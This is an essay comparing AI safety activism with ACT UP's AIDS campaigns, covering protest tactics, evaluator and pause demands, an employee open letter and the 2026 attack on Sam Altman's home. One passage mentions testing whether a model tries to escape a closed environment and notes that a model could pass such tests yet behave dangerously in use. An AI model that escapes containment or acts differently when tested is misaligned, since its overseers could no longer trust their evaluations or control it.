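| Protesters kept to nonviolence | Members trained for arrest and did not attack people | The main groups reject violence, but can't control everyone who joins their online forums | Mostly |

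The absence of victims weakens AI safety activists' position most. David France, who wrote a history of AIDS activism, told Michigan Public that ACT UP's members "had united in anger". A reporter who doubted them could talk to a patient whom a rule was keeping out of a drug trial. AI safety activists believe they are in danger too, but they can't claim to know the danger from experience, and if they are right, the officials they lobby are also in danger.

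*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* concedes that climate change is already breaking temperature records, while the AI system that activists fear does not exist. It therefore relies on probabilities. In a 2021 survey, 44 researchers working to reduce existential risk from AI gave a median estimate of that risk of 32.5 percent. The essay compares this with a meteor that has a 10 percent chance of hitting Earth. But people who chose to work on this risk probably think it is larger than other researchers do. Their answers also ranged from 2 to 98 percent, so an official could cite a figure to support almost any policy.

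AI already harms some people, such as women whose faces appear in fake pornography. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, wants organizers to put the people most affected at the center of the movement because they will "fight the hardest". According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, these people are the least represented in AI safety. The crowd at the March 2026 demonstration in San Francisco was mostly male and nearly all white. ACT UP's leading treatment activists were also mostly white men, but many of them had the disease. Broader recruitment would help bring in the people AI already harms, though addressing their harms, for example by banning fake pornography, would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

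Researchers also needed AIDS patients' cooperation, since a trial without participants fails. The closest equivalent in AI is skilled labor. According to Waging Nonviolence, Google backed out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI in drone warfare, after employees protested. Activists outside the companies have no comparable way to withhold cooperation, although customers could stop paying.

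### Where ACT UP is a good precedent

ACT UP's main lesson for a small movement is that it can win a concession without first winning over the public. Only a small fraction of ACT UP's members did the detailed work on drug trials. Small AI protests can also get attention if activists time them well. When Sam Altman spoke at University College London in May 2023, many news outlets reported on a small protest there, partly because journalists were already covering his visits to world leaders.

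Technical knowledge could also help AI safety activists with legislators. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026) summarizes an attendee's account of PauseAI's meetings with congressional staff. The attendee thought pairing someone who knew the technology with someone who knew policy worked especially well. The staff asked useful questions, though it was hard to tell whether the meetings had changed anything. ACT UP's specialists had similar conversations with Fauci's institute for over a year before he endorsed parallel track.

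The activists' best evidence of sympathetic insiders is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By "automated" development, they meant AI systems taking over AI research, which they thought could happen soon.

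The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a saved copy of the list). The count later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Willison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it (Fortune, 2026, lists several of the senior names). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi called it the most important open letter in years.

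The signatories resemble Fauci in the spring of 1990, when he already wanted activists on his committees but had to overcome his colleagues' resistance. Outside pressure might likewise strengthen employees who want their company to be more careful. But the signatories asked for tools to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now. Fauci could open the committees himself, while most employees can't change their company's plans. Amodei has that power at Anthropic, but a company that slows down alone may simply lose its lead, which is presumably why the letter asked for an international effort. It is unknown whether the marches outside these companies' offices influenced anyone who signed.

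The Treatment Action Group (TAG) is a closer match than the ACT UP of 1988 for AI safety activists who want restraint. TAG's members were informed critics who wanted new drugs but thought companies should test them properly before selling them, so they asked the FDA to wait for better evidence on saquinavir. Many people in AI safety would describe themselves in a similar way.

TAG's results were modest, however, even though it was defending an existing law, the 1962 requirement that companies show a drug works. No federal law requires an AI company to show that a new model is safe before releasing it, so AI activists would first have to win such a requirement.

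### Why restraint is harder to win

Faster drug approval suited drug companies and free-market politicians, but a pause in AI would cost AI companies and their investors money. Leading the Future, the industry's network of political funds, has reported raising over $75 million and claims a total of $140 million. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* argued that no earlier campaign against a technology had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying.

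In reply, the essay cites Germany, which phased out nuclear power even though a 2010 law extending the reactors' lives offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. This shows that a very profitable industry can lose. But Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed her policy after the Fukushima meltdown in Japan, when the Greens were threatening her party in state elections. Germany could also close its reactors without any other country's consent.

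American officials also worry that China would continue if the United States stopped. *Go Mobilize* points out that warnings about powerful AI can add to this worry. An official who believes that powerful AI will arrive soon may want to keep a rival from building it first. ACT UP did not have this problem. If a foreign regulator approved an AIDS drug sooner, the FDA looked slow, which helped the activists.

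Campaigners have sometimes influenced policy on strategic weapons anyway. During the 1980s the American movement for a nuclear freeze won referendums in nine states, and President Reagan went from suggesting that the Soviets had manipulated the protesters to telling them, "I'm with you". Agreements with the Soviet Union followed, though many other things affected them, including a new Soviet leader. The freeze campaigners could also point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki as evidence of what nuclear weapons do. AI activists are asking officials to act before a comparable disaster has happened, and if a pause prevented one, skeptics could say there had never been any danger.

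AI safety activists could respond by asking for tests with results that people can check, such as whether a model tries to escape from a closed environment. But a model could pass a laboratory test and still behave dangerously in ordinary use, just as AZT raised CD4 counts in the Concorde trial without prolonging lives.

### Two demands put through ACT UP's steps

ACT UP would research an issue, decide on a demand, ask for it to be met, and protest if refused. Two common AI safety demands show how far activists could get with this routine: that companies let independent evaluators work inside their offices, and that there be an international halt to the most advanced AI.

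Activists can find out which models a company tests, who tests them and what the testers may publish. They then have to agree on who should choose the evaluators, how evaluators will get access to models before release, and what will protect them from dismissal if they report bad news. Activists can take these terms to a chief executive, who can let the evaluators in without a new law.

The demand to "let in independent evaluators" is too vague, because a company could agree to it and still limit what the evaluators see. The White House accord of September 2026 already covers an outside auditor, so executives can plausibly say they accept the principle. Anyone could see that Burroughs Wellcome's price cut fell short of ACT UP's demand, but it's much harder to show that an evaluator has too little access, because only the company knows what it has left out. A better demand would name an outside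 body to choose the evaluators, guarantee them a certain number of weeks with each new model and let them publish without the company's approval. Activists could then protest if a company refused any of those terms.

They could also ask a legislature to make evaluation compulsory. California tried something similar in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to have annual outside audits. Several AI companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A campaign could at least have targeted Newsom, because he was a single official with the power to sign it.

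PauseAI wants the United States and China to stop frontier AI development by treaty, and its members have taken this demand to Congress. No one they meet can grant it alone. A congressional aide can brief a senator, but the Senate cannot approve a treaty that the president has not negotiated, and the president cannot sign for China. If the activists protested anyway, the person they embarrassed could truthfully say that the decision belonged to someone else. ACT UP's Day of Desperation had the same problem.

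Activists can avoid this problem by asking one person for a smaller step. Stop the AI Race has asked chief executives to commit to a pause on condition that all their competitors pause too. An executive can agree to that quickly, but the promise requires little of them if nobody expects the condition to be met. The activists would then have to demand inspections that would let rivals trust one another. The employees' letter could help, because it includes a request for tools of this kind.

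### Advocates disagree about disruption

People in AI safety have historically advised companies and officials privately, which Transformer calls an "inside game". They therefore have more access to lose than ACT UP had in 1987. Some of the largest AI companies grew partly out of concerns about AI safety. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, compared this to finding that people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies.

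The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would waste two advantages, the credibility of experts and most people's already existing, if vague, support for regulation. He argues that organizers would have to take up causes such as child safety and data centers to attract a large following, and that the resulting laws could fail to address extinction. A 2025 survey by the group Seismic supports part of his argument, since existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

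McCoy draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. He expects Congress to legislate on AI anyway and to listen to whichever groups have organized voters, so people who worry about extinction need allies among those who worry about jobs or surveillance. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, agrees, and told Transformer that the cautious approach was not "getting anywhere". Those who favor protest often cite SB 1047, a bill that failed despite being moderate.

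Another argument concerns who gets to decide on a disruptive protest. In an online exchange under a post in *Alistair's Shortform*, a critic argued that a small minority could blockade OpenAI even if most people in AI safety thought this would spread images of killer robots and make serious research look crazy. Everyone would then have to live with the result. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When many people are free to act, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to do so. The critic wanted activists to consult others first.

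ACT UP's rules only partly protected against this. Members debated the cathedral protest beforehand, but Tom Keane still crushed a communion wafer. A stricter rule that let opponents block a project might also have stopped the needle exchange.

Stop AI has gone furthest in the other direction. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one of its organizers announced that members would repeatedly block a gate at OpenAI until a court jailed them to await trial. They planned to plead necessity, the defense that they broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. The organizer hoped that winning might leave them free to keep blocking the offices. Climate activists have had mixed results with this defense. The plan is also much riskier than ACT UP's usual one, because ACT UP's members mostly expected minor charges and their protests could succeed even if they all pleaded guilty.

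Some advocates are too confident that people exaggerate the danger of backfire and that a peaceful protest will at worst have no effect. The experiments on extreme protest found that tactics such as blocking a highway reduced support for the movement. A commenter on *Explaining the Joke* argues that support for a movement is different from support for its cause, and that a protest can attract new activists while annoying everyone else. The commenter thinks the public's support for action on AI risk is broad but lukewarm. If so, a movement might gain more from a few hundred new organizers than it loses from a slightly worse reputation. But this depends on whether its targets need public approval. A governor who has to sign a bill may care more about the movement's reputation than an FDA commissioner did.

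### What the attack on Sam Altman changed

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco, starting a fire but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly smashed the glass doors with a chair and threatened to kill anyone inside. He was carrying a document that warned of "our impending extinction" and advocated violence (The Advocate, *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO*). He faces federal charges as well as state charges of attempted murder and arson (Fox 11 Los Angeles, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

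The attack put PauseAI and Stop AI on the defensive (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the violence and said that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. Some commentators called him a PauseAI activist on the basis of this thin connection. Stop AI had a more serious problem, because one of its co-founders had allegedly assaulted another leader in 2025 after saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me".

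Critics of the movement blamed its language. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt asking how long "the people fueling AI panic" could avoid responsibility. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the country should reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman said that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* was skeptical of that appeal because AI executives had themselves helped raise the alarm.

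AI safety advocates quickly condemned the attack, and Zvi's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* collects some of their statements. Many people outside the field were less disapproving. On Instagram, some joked about the attack or asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. The attack gave both sides of the dispute over protest a new argument. Those who distrust popular movements could say that talk of extinction had reached someone willing to kill. On the other side, Transformer argued that angry people need an organized, peaceful outlet, and that decades of warnings about climate change had not led to frequent attacks on oil executives.

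One attack is too little evidence to show whether a larger movement would have drawn the suspect into lawful protest or given him a bigger audience. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) noted no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time. The damage to the movement seems to have been limited so far. Less than four months after the attack, over a thousand AI company employees signed the letter on pacing AI development, and PauseAI's sign-ups increased that summer. Both numbers might have been higher without the attack, but neither fits the fear that it would make people avoid the subject altogether.

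ACT UP offers little guidance on preventing violence. Its members attacked reputations and occupied offices, but no one linked to the group tried to kill an official or an executive. An AI group can copy ACT UP's training in nonviolence and expel members who reject it, but these measures do not reach a stranger who reads its forum. Careful language may be the most useful precaution. John Sherman lost a job at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the wording.

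### ACT UP is famous because it won

Activists study ACT UP because it succeeded, which distorts the lessons they draw by making its methods look more reliable than they were. In 2020, Waging Nonviolence's *What activists who fought the AIDS crisis can teach us about organizing* offered the group as a model for campaigns over the coronavirus. The Forge, a magazine for organizers, credits it with winning experimental treatments "for all people with AIDS", although the parallel track program covered only patients who could not join a trial.

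Suppose 20 small, disruptive campaigns all had expert members and allies inside the government, and two of them won. Someone who studied only those two might conclude that these features lead to victory, even though the other 18 campaigns had the same features and failed.

Operation Rescue, an anti-abortion group active at the same time as ACT UP, failed. Thousands of its members went to jail for blockading abortion clinics, and they believed, like ACT UP's members, that people were dying while officials did nothing. In 1992 the Supreme Court upheld the core of the right to abortion. The following year an anti-abortion gunman killed a doctor in Florida, and in 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to blockade a clinic. The Court did overturn the right to abortion in 2022, but only after decades of elections and judicial appointments, long after the blockades had faded. Operation Rescue's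 members were committed and willing to face arrest, as ACT UP's were, but they wanted to take away something that many people valued. For AI activists, the law against blockades is also a warning that violence by outsiders can make officials less tolerant of peaceful disruption.

*Efficacy of AI Activism* mentions Just Stop Oil while discussing unsuccessful protests, but this example is less certain. The group stopped its campaign in 2025 because the British government had adopted its original demand, an end to new oil and gas licenses, though the governing party had its own reasons for that policy. A researcher could reasonably count the campaign as a success, a failure or neither, depending on whether they judge it by the policy outcome or by the protesters' effect on it.

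A list of famous campaigns can leave out quick successes as well as little-known failures. If protesters help stop a technology early, people may later assume that it would never have worked and forget the protest.

For a fair comparison, researchers would have to choose campaigns before looking at how they ended, for example by including every group that used direct action against a federal agency between 1970 and 2000. They would include groups that wanted restraint as well as groups that wanted access, and compare them with groups that pursued similar aims by lobbying alone. They would also have to define success in advance, for instance as the target granting a specific demand within five years, and record other pressures on the target to grant it. They should count each demand separately, which would add several ACT UP failures to the comparison, including the occupation of Burroughs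 Wellcome in April 1989 and most of the Day of Desperation.
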